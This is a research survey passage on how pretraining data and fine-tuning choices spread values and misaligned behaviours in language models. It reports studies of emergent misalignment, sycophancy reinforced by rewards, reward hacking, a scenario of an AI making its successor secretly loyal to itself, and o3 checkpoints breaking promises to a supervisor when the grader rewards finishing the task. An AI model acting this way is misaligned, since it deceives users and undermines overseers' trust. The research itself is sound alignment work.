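Fine-tuning often selects a behaviour that pretraining has already made available. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, asked models for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9, in 100 different wordings. The pretrained models' preferences varied widely with the wording. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all wordings gave similar preferences, close to those one wording had produced before fine-tuning. Some resemblance was likely anyway, because they chose the closest match from the 100 wordings.

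If fine-tuning selects among inherited behaviours, then pretraining text about AI systems could influence which ones an assistant adopts. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-weight models on about 550 billion tokens each. One model received ordinary data, and another received data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

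The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

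| Pretraining data | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to scenarios they did not cover, while the bad examples had a small effect limited to the scenarios they covered. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples still chose the misaligned action less often, 9% of the time compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary one after fine-tuning, so later training can reverse a pretraining effect.

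These effects were measured on multiple-choice answers, and Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one pretraining run per condition. Their error bars cover variation across question wordings but not across seeds. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, so a model can start with a strong tendency to choose aligned actions and still become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning.

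It is less clear when such text has to appear. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2% with late addition and 13.2% with addition throughout. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that timing mattered much more. They inserted short first-person reflections, written to follow a set of principles, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on these reflections from the beginning, and another only near the end.

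The two models each had three billion weights and received identical fine-tuning. On moral dilemmas unlike the training data, the early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late model and a model with no reflections ranked learning and creativity highest. The early model also chose risky actions 19 percentage points less often. This advantage was only about 4 points in smaller models trained on less text. Late reflections were at least as good at helping the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers, so the best timing depends on the behaviour. The benefits shrank when the fine-tuning answers did not match the character introduced in pretraining.

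A few clear examples can override even a strong inherited tendency. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained one model on documents about dispatchers who assign trading ships by following a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, much as honesty and agreement do in the divisor problems. When the motives later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time.

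Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time. An inherited preference for honesty might likewise decide how a model generalizes from the divisor problems as they stand, but might no longer do so if a few examples showed the assistant confirming wrong answers. Asking the model about its values might not reveal the change, because the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

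## Fine-tuning experiments that vary the model, the settings and the data

A developer who fine-tunes a model chooses the model, the examples, the learning rate, the number of steps and the layers to update. It is hard to measure how each choice affects how far a value generalizes, because the same choices also affect how well the model learns the value. If one model gives dangerous medical advice 90% of the time and another does so 20% of the time, the first will probably also give dangerous advice about home repairs more often, even if both generalize in the same way.

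### A line linking in-domain and out-of-domain rates

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models under many settings and plotted how often a behaviour appeared in one domain against how often it appeared in another. Four were transformers: Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion weights. The fifth, Falcon Mamba-7B, uses Mamba layers instead of attention.

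In some runs, the training data contained unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports. One answer told a beginner skateboarder to start with flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The tests also covered cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. In other runs, the assistant learned to endorse users' false beliefs about law or medicine, and the tests also covered finance, security and sport. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the trained behaviour.

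If p is the share of answers that show the behaviour, its probit is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1 and that of 16% is about −1. Suppose each answer has a hidden "unsafeness" score that varies normally around the model's average, and an answer counts as unsafe when its score passes a threshold. The probit is then the number of standard deviations by which the average exceeds the threshold. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have infinite probits, so Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the rate for k unsafe answers out of n as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1).

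They then fitted a straight line for each pair of domains:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The slope β measures how fast the behaviour spreads as the model learns it, and the intercept α sets the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%. The table uses a made-up intercept of −0.5 to show the effect of the slope.

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, β = 0.6 | Out-of-domain rate, β = 0.4 |
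|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 61% | 51% |
| 99% | 81% | 67% |

For each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). For medical advice and home repairs, it explained 97%. The lines differed between pairs, so the subjects of the training data and the test both affect how far a behaviour spreads.

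The good fit partly reflects the wide range of learning rates, from 10^−8, which teaches a model almost nothing, to 10^−2. If in-domain and out-of-domain rates both rise with training, they will correlate strongly over such a range, even if the relationship between them differs from model to model. After training on extreme sports, for example, OLMo had a slope of 0.16 on medical questions, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. With an intercept of −0.5 and an in-domain rate of 90%, slopes of 0.16, 0.39 and 0.66 would give out-of-domain rates of 38%, 50% and 64%. The shared line is a useful approximation, but it fits some models much better than others.

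Falcon Mamba's results are evidence that the pattern does not depend on attention. They do not isolate the effect of architecture, because the five models also differ in their pretraining data and earlier fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues used AdamW for every run, so the study does not test the effect of the optimizer, and SGD or Muon might produce a different line.

### Most settings move a model along the line

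Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate for all five models and tested other settings on the larger Qwen model. LoRA, at ranks from 1 to 256, and full fine-tuning gave slopes that differed by at most 0.13. Changing the weight decay from 0 to 0.1 also changed the slope by at most 0.13. These settings reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. They are therefore of little use to a developer who wants a model to keep the trained behaviour but confine it to one domain.

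Mukherjee and colleagues found a larger effect when they froze all but three consecutive layers. Updating the last three layers instead of the first three lowered the slope for unsafe behaviour in all ten pairs of domains and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope fell from 0.63 to 0.37. In the larger Qwen model, updating only the last three layers also gave lower slopes than updating the whole model, with a median difference of 0.28.

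A lower slope does not guarantee less spread, as the first row of the invented example shows. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared runs that had nearly the same in-domain rate of unsafe answers, but in which either the first or the last three layers had been updated. Across all 1,450 comparisons, the out-of-domain rate was a median of only 2 percentage points lower when the last layers were updated. The choice of layers mattered mostly when both models had learned the behaviour well. Where both gave unsafe in-domain answers at least half the time, the median reduction was 28 points, and the late-layer model had the lower out-of-domain rate in 94% of comparisons.

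Freezing layers restricts which functions training can reach from the pretrained weights, although the architecture can still represent the same functions. LoRA also restricts training, and at rank 1 it has far fewer trainable parameters than three full layers, yet it barely changed the slope. Where the model is updated therefore seems to matter more than how many parameters are trained.

It is not clear why location matters. Perhaps early layers contain general features that many domains share. Mukherjee and colleagues tested a related idea by adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations of one layer at a time, without changing any weights. Adding it to the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, so the effect did not fall steadily with depth. The layers where a behaviour is easiest to trigger are therefore not necessarily those where training makes it spread furthest.

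The late-layer effect also appeared on a reading-comprehension task scored against reference answers, so it is not specific to harmful behaviour. Updating later layers gave lower slopes between the original test and tests on other kinds of text or in other languages. A developer who used late-layer training to limit the spread of a harmful behaviour might therefore also limit how far desirable behaviour generalizes.

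For sycophancy, depth made almost no difference. Models trained on either the first or last layers were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the training domain. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily, but the test prompts might explain part of the difference. All the sycophancy data came from one source, and in both published training examples the user gives a name and then states a belief. If the prompts in other domains have the same form, they may differ from the training data in subject and little else. By contrast, the unsafe-advice tests on cooking, home repairs and other new subjects used questions that a language model wrote separately. Prompt similarity could also help explain why Gemma's sycophancy about divisors spread only weakly to capital cities, where the questions looked less like the training problems.

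### Training loss, learning schedules and early stopping

If training longer mainly moves a model along a line, models with lower training loss should be more misaligned. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in most combinations of model and dataset they tested. They then looked for exceptions by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with learning-rate schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it in cycles.

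The researchers checked, for every pair of runs, whether the one with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the pairs where it did, the largest gap in alignment score measures how much a lucky choice of schedule could help. This gap was 16 to 17 points with only 24 test questions, but about 1.5 to 4 points with 200 or more, so most of the apparent benefit came from having too few questions.

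This is only a weak test of whether a better solution exists. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate produced very similar loss curves, and the smoother schedules also converged to similar losses, so the runs may all have ended in the same region of weight space. Zhang and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, and full fine-tuning might reach solutions that their models could not.

Schreiber and Goldstein reached a more optimistic conclusion about insecure code. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then scored its completions of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. They saved copies of the model throughout a run of about 40 steps, which let them find the last point before a significant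 difference appeared. The table lists every open-model run that ended in misalignment.

| Model | Seed | Final difference (scale of 0 to 10) | Last safe step | Insecure-code skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
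| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give access to intermediate models, so the GPT-4o run instead used a learning rate of 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. "Safe" here means only that the test found no significant difference, so a model labeled safe could still be slightly more misaligned.

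Early stopping failed when the models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only about 39% of the task, and none could keep 90% of the skill without misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between the training data and the test, which both concern harm to people.

The two studies agree that misalignment grows as training continues. An early-stopped model usually has a higher training loss than a fully trained one, so a benefit from early stopping does not contradict the finding that no schedule gave a clearly better result at equal loss. The studies differ mainly in what they count as learning the task. A model's rate of writing insecure code can stop rising while its loss continues to fall, because the loss also depends on how much probability the model gives to the exact wording of each answer. Risky financial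 advice may also resemble medical advice more than it resembles code, in which case early stopping might not help with it.

The insecure-code results are harder to reconcile with a single probit line. In two runs, the model had fully learned the skill before it became misaligned, so its out-of-domain rate kept rising after its in-domain rate had stopped. A measurement ceiling could explain this. Rates of 99% and 99.9% have very different probits (2.3 and 3.1) but would be hard to tell apart in a test with a few hundred examples. It is also possible that code does not follow such a line, since Mukherjee and colleagues studied advice, not code.

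### Differences between models and between random seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each open model with two random seeds. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Llama-3.1-70B had a significant difference of 2.06 with one seed and a non-significant 0.99 with the other, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have called it either vulnerable or safe. The last safe training step for Qwen3-235B was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other, so a stopping point chosen from one run could be too late for the next.

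Seeds also matter when the training data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on general instruction data with all safety-related questions removed, using five seeds for each setting. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning always raised this share, but in the most extreme case the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Some of that range came from randomness in generating the answers, because repeated tests of one fine-tuned model also gave different results.

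This variation makes it risky to rank models on one run each. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, using one seed per combination. The models' average increase in misaligned behaviour ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. A gap that large is unlikely to come from the seed alone, but several models in the middle differed by only about 0.02. The error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

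Model size explains some of these differences, depending on the data. With insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), and only models with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned with both seeds. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights. Much smaller models can also become misaligned when the data are closer to the harmful behaviour, as happened with medical advice.

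Fine-tuning hardly changed Qwen3.8-27B's behaviour on any dataset. Its architecture, which combines attention with Mamba-style layers, may have protected it. But Domingues and colleagues note a possible flaw in the comparison, because their LoRA setup changed the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers and left the corresponding components of the other 48 untouched. Unsafe behaviour did spread in Falcon Mamba, which uses no attention, when Mukherjee and colleagues trained it. Comparing models at equal in-domain rates would help show whether Qwen3.8-27B resists the spread of a behaviour or learned less of it.

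### Keeping the questions and changing the answers

Several experiments isolate the effect of the data by training a model on the same questions with different answers. Domingues and colleagues did this for 12 of their 13 datasets. Models trained on the good answers showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the subject of the questions and the LoRA setup are not enough to cause it.

However, training on good answers can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from an online forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too.

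One possible reason is that people's answers differ from what the model would have written. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in their two instruction datasets, then fine-tuning it on its own answers. It then fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than the same model trained on the original answers. Both runs used the same procedure, including LoRA and reduced numerical precision, so the loss of safety came mainly from the content or style of the original answers. This loss differs from emergent misalignment, because a model that no longer refuses unsafe requests may still give ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

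### Deep values and surface preferences

Changing the answers shows that the data matter, but not what a model infers when the data have more than one explanation. Ashkinaze and colleagues designed the Deep Value Benchmark to test this. In their example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to be family doctors. A healthcare assistant could infer that the patient values having a say in treatment, or merely that the patient likes family doctors.

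The benchmark contains 400 such combinations of two values, two surface features and a context. The deep values come from lists of moral duties and social values, such as justice, tradition and avoiding harm. The surface features are stylistic traits that human raters judged shallow, such as formal or informal language.

When value and style pointed to different options, the models followed the value 30% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger models followed the value slightly less often than smaller ones overall. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) 42%. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they often focused on surface features in their reasoning.

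The number of examples barely affected scores, which were 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. This is expected because every example fits both explanations, as in the divisor problems. The outcome then depends on the models' existing bias, which usually favours style in this test.

When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which value a user held, the models identified the matching option with high accuracy, so their low scores came from difficulty inferring the value from the user's choices. People also did well when told the value, but the researchers did not report how people perform on the test itself, so it is unclear how far 30% is below human performance.

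The benchmark also has models predict another person's choices, and these predictions may not reflect the values the models themselves act on. A fine-tuning version would train a model on its own choices between such options and then swap the styles. The experiment with the shipping dispatchers came close to this design, and the text the model had trained on earlier largely determined which motive it followed.

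### Response length, judges and thresholds

Some reported effects come from accidental features of the data, including one case in which a little safe training seemed to make a model resistant to becoming misaligned again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. The first harmful phase made the model misaligned. As few as 40 safe examples then removed most of the misalignment, and a second harmful phase did not bring it back.

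The safe answers, however, were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, a second harmful phase made the model misaligned again. The difference in length explains the apparent resistance, but not the original misalignment, which appeared before the model saw any of the long answers. The result comes from a single model, but it is a good reason to match answer lengths in any experiment that compares datasets.

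The judge's rubric can change the measured rate even more. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers with two rubrics. Under their own, which lists specific dangers such as playing down serious symptoms, 25.4% of answers were unsafe. Under the rubric from the original emergent misalignment experiment, which is about how well an answer fits human values, only 4.3% were misaligned. Nearly all the disagreements were answers that failed only under the first rubric. Careless advice can be dangerous without seeming hostile, so the two rubrics probably measure different things.

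The main patterns held under either rubric. For medical advice and home repairs, in-domain and out-of-domain rates still followed a line, and updating late layers still gave a lower slope than updating early ones. The relationship between domains is more reliable than any single percentage, because training on bad instead of good medical advice raised the rate of unsafe home-repair advice by 34 to 96 percentage points under one rubric and by at most 10 under the other.

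Gupta and colleagues found that rescoring the same answers with another judge or threshold can substantially change the misalignment rate. Partly in response, Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Two judges from different companies score each answer, and the benchmark excludes items from the training domain. It also tests general ability, because a model that has become less capable may give wrong answers that look dishonest. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, lost nearly 7 points of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect this loss.

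EMERGE compares the rate r of a behaviour before fine-tuning with the rate r′ afterwards:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Dividing by 1 − r adjusts for how common a behaviour already was. If a model was deceptive in 60% of cases and fine-tuning raises this to 76%, Δ is 0.4, although the rate rose by 16 points. This adjustment matters for deception because the original models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases.

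Across 104 fine-tuned models, the eight questions from the original experiment were a reasonable guide to the total amount of change in behaviour (rank correlation 0.84) but a poor guide to which behaviours changed. When two models had identical rates on those questions, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what resampling the test items would produce. Models trained on bad mathematics scored zero on the eight questions, yet their deception score rose by 0.31, so a study that used only those questions could miss a loss of honesty.

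## How the training objective changes which values spread

Most of the fine-tuning experiments described so far trained models to reproduce given answers. Developers also train models on preferences between answers, and on rewards for answers the models write themselves. Adam works with all of these methods, so the training objective can change while the optimizer stays the same. PPO and GRPO, two popular reinforcement learning algorithms, only produce a gradient, which a separate optimizer such as Adam or Muon then turns into changes to the weights.

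### What each method rewards

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights along the average of

∇ log π(y|x)

over the answers in a dataset, which people or other models wrote. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning uses the average of

A(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)

over answers that the model itself has just written. The advantage A is positive for answers that earn more reward than usual and negative for those that earn less.

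A comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning varies both where the answers come from and how much weight each one gets. If the weight A were 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, a reinforcement learning step would be a supervised fine-tuning step on the model's own correct answers.

GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Likewise, if the user is always right in the divisor problems, honesty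 and agreement earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favor one over the other.

Preference optimization starts from pairs of answers, of which one is marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes

−log σ(β [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

where y_w is the better answer, y_l is the worse one, π_ref is the model before this stage and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. SimPO drops the comparison with π_ref and uses the average log-probability per token. PPO can use the same pairs to train a separate reward model, which then scores the language model's own answers. It usually adds a penalty for moving away from π_ref.

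### Supervised training sets stances, and later training can move them

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimization. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. They treated a model's average stance on a topic as its value on that topic. This measure is coarse because opposing immigration on economic grounds counts the same as opposing it on cultural grounds.

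The supervised stage had large, early effects that depended on the dataset. Neither WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, nor Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, was meant to teach opinions about immigration. But training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

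Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard preference datasets and concluded that this stage rarely changes values. The table shows how many percentage points training on one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, changed the probability of a supportive answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

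The changes are small for abortion, but the effects of PPO and SimPO on climate change are hard to call minimal.

The better and worse answers in these datasets often differ in style or tone but take the same stance, so training on them provides little signal to change the model's stance. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, Llama-3-3B's support for immigration rose by 53 points with DPO, 15 with SimPO and 0 with PPO. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model towards opposition without making it the dominant stance.

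DPO's loss helps explain the asymmetry, because it depends only on how far the odds have moved from their starting point. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a stance's probability from 40% to 87%, but from 5% to only 34%. PPO's result depends partly on its settings, since a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model allowed larger shifts. PPO also trains on the model's own answers, while DPO trains on opposing answers that the model might rarely write itself.

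These experiments hold the preference pairs fixed, so they are good evidence that the training method affects which stance a model adopts. They are weaker evidence of how far a value spreads, because the synthetic pairs covered the same 11 topics as the test.

### Why training on a model's own answers may change it less

Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that online reinforcement learning, which trains on fresh answers from the current model, forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is that it moves the model a shorter distance. A common measure of this distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

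KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π₀ is the starting model and the sum runs over all possible answers.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the starting model gives one 40% of the time, the other 10%, and a wrong answer 50%. If the model is trained on its own correct answers in their original proportions, it ends up giving them 80% and 20% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is then log 2, or 0.69, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. If it is instead trained on supervised demonstrations that always use the rarer answer, it is also always right, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30. Reinforcement learning can also concentrate on the answer that was already more common, but the divergence is then at most 0.92.

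The advantage in this example comes from the source of the answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers would also give 0.69. Training on all of its own answers, right and wrong, would on average not change the model, because the average of ∇ log π over a model's own answers is zero. The source of the answers may also explain why Llama-3.2-1B kept more of its safety training when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers it had written itself. They used supervised fine-tuning, so a model can benefit from its own data without any reward.

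### Rewards can spread traits they do not target

Staying close to the starting model does not prevent a particular trait from spreading. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average score T then changes by

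ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

where both terms are averages over the old model's answers. The first term is positive if the update favours answers that show the trait. The second covers changes in the scores themselves, and it is zero if the score depends only on the text of the prompt and answer.

For example, suppose 40% of answers are sycophantic and an update makes each of them 15% more likely. The others must become 10% less likely for the probabilities to add up to 1. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.15 − 0.4 = 0.06, so the share of sycophantic answers rises to 46%. The equation assumes only that the update does not give probability to answers that had none before.

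Soubki and colleagues tested it with a task much like the divisor problems. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt suggested an answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run. They then measured how often the model switched its answer to match a wrong suggestion.

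The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion when the training suggestions had been right at least half the time. At 10% or 25% accuracy, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. A model that is weak at arithmetic can earn more reward by agreeing with suggestions that are right half the time than by guessing among four options. The runs within each seed used the same arithmetic problems and reward rule, so the accuracy of the suggestions determined whether sycophancy spread.

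The Price equation estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes. This shows that the sampling method works, but it does not test a theory of why the trait spread, because the equation is an identity. The equation also requires the probabilities after the update, so it cannot forecast training.

*Beam Model Technical Report* offers a forecast based on the model before reinforcement learning. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that appears in a share p of answers with mean advantage Ā gains, per batch, a log-weight of

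k · p · Ā

where k depends on the training recipe. If the behaviour's rewards are g standard deviations above those of the alternatives, Ā is (1 − p)g and the gain is k·p(1 − p)·g. A behaviour at 50% therefore gains about 25 times as much per batch as one at 1% with the same reward advantage. The research group Geodesic describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect in a toy model.

The Beam team found that the supervised checkpoint predicts alignment-related behaviours, but that reinforcement learning can greatly change how often they occur. The small drifts in *Value Drifts* are compatible with this finding if the standard preference data gave competing stances nearly equal rewards. If a supervised stage makes one value common, later training will have little effect on it unless the reward favours an alternative that the model already shows often enough for training to reinforce it.

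### Siding with the grader in o3

Training on a reward can also teach a model to attend to the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developers' intentions behave the same way, just as an honest model and one that agrees with the user do when the user is right.

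A model can be reward-seeking without reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that considers faking its way through a coding test but solves the problem properly because it expects a grader to catch the fake.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to separate the two explanations. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They put the claims in training documents because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

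They applied this to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. Most of the difference at that checkpoint therefore comes from the model becoming honest when it believes that honesty earns reward.

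On 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader's coding style over that of users or developers also tended to grow during training, though the trend varied between evaluations. The trend was weak or absent in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from documents. In a separate test, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

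The o3 checkpoints come from one run, so architecture and pretraining data cannot explain why reward-seeking increased during reinforcement learning. But Højmark and colleagues had no matching run with a different objective on the same tasks, so they could not tell whether the reward, the choice of tasks or the use of the model's own answers caused the increase. vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* by comparing Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear, so more reinforcement learning does not always make a model more reward-seeking.

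### Why varied training could favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Task variety may be one such pressure. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it becomes dominant even when it starts out very rare.

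A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose 2,000 updates are divided equally among N environments. Each environment has its own trick for earning reward, and a general strategy earns the same reward in all of them. Every update adds 0.01 to the log-weight of the local trick and of the general strategy, but only the general strategy keeps its gains in other environments. It gains 20 in total, while each trick gains 20/N. If the general strategy starts out a million times less likely than each trick, the final odds are:

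| Environments | Odds after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 for the trick |
| 2 | 45 to 1 for the trick |
| 4 | 3 to 1 for the general strategy |
| 10 | 66 to 1 for the general strategy |

The calculation assumes that gains carry over completely between environments and that rare strategies grow as fast as common ones. Under the Beam team's formula, a strategy this rare would barely grow, so the outcome depends heavily on the second assumption. Whether the first assumption holds may depend on the optimizer. In the routing experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, a shared rule had an advantage under SGD because it received gradients from many combinations, but spectral descent removed that advantage. The same mechanism could also help a value that developers want, if it earns reward in many environments.

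### Separating the objective, the data and the optimizer

The effect of swapping optimizers is harder to interpret in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Two supervised runs can use Adam and Muon on the same examples. In reinforcement learning, the two models differ after the first update, so they write different answers and then train on different data. If the Muon model ends up more sycophantic, Muon might increase sycophancy on any data, or a small early difference might have produced more sycophantic answers for later updates to reinforce. Researchers could check by recording the answers and rewards from one run and training a model with each optimizer on them, although the recorded answers would become less like those each model would write as training went on.

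The objective and the source of the answers also need separate tests. Using Adam throughout, researchers could train one copy of a model on correct answers written by people and another on its own correct answers to the same questions. Both copies would have the same supervised objective, so a difference between them would come from the source of the answers. A third copy, trained with GRPO, would show the combined effect of penalizing wrong answers and continually collecting new ones. If the first two copies differed as much in sycophancy as the first and third, researchers would not need the reward to explain the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

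## Predicting how a fine-tuned value will extend

Suppose a developer plans to train a model to give honest feedback on creative work. Before training, the developer wants to know whether the honesty will extend to other subjects, such as business plans, and whether other values will change, such as respect for users' choices. A forecast has to start from the model, the value and the training recipe, which includes the data, objective, optimizer and settings. Some predictors use only the model before fine-tuning. Others also need measurements from models that have already been fine-tuned, so they help less with deciding whether to train at all.

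### Training on 66 values, one at a time

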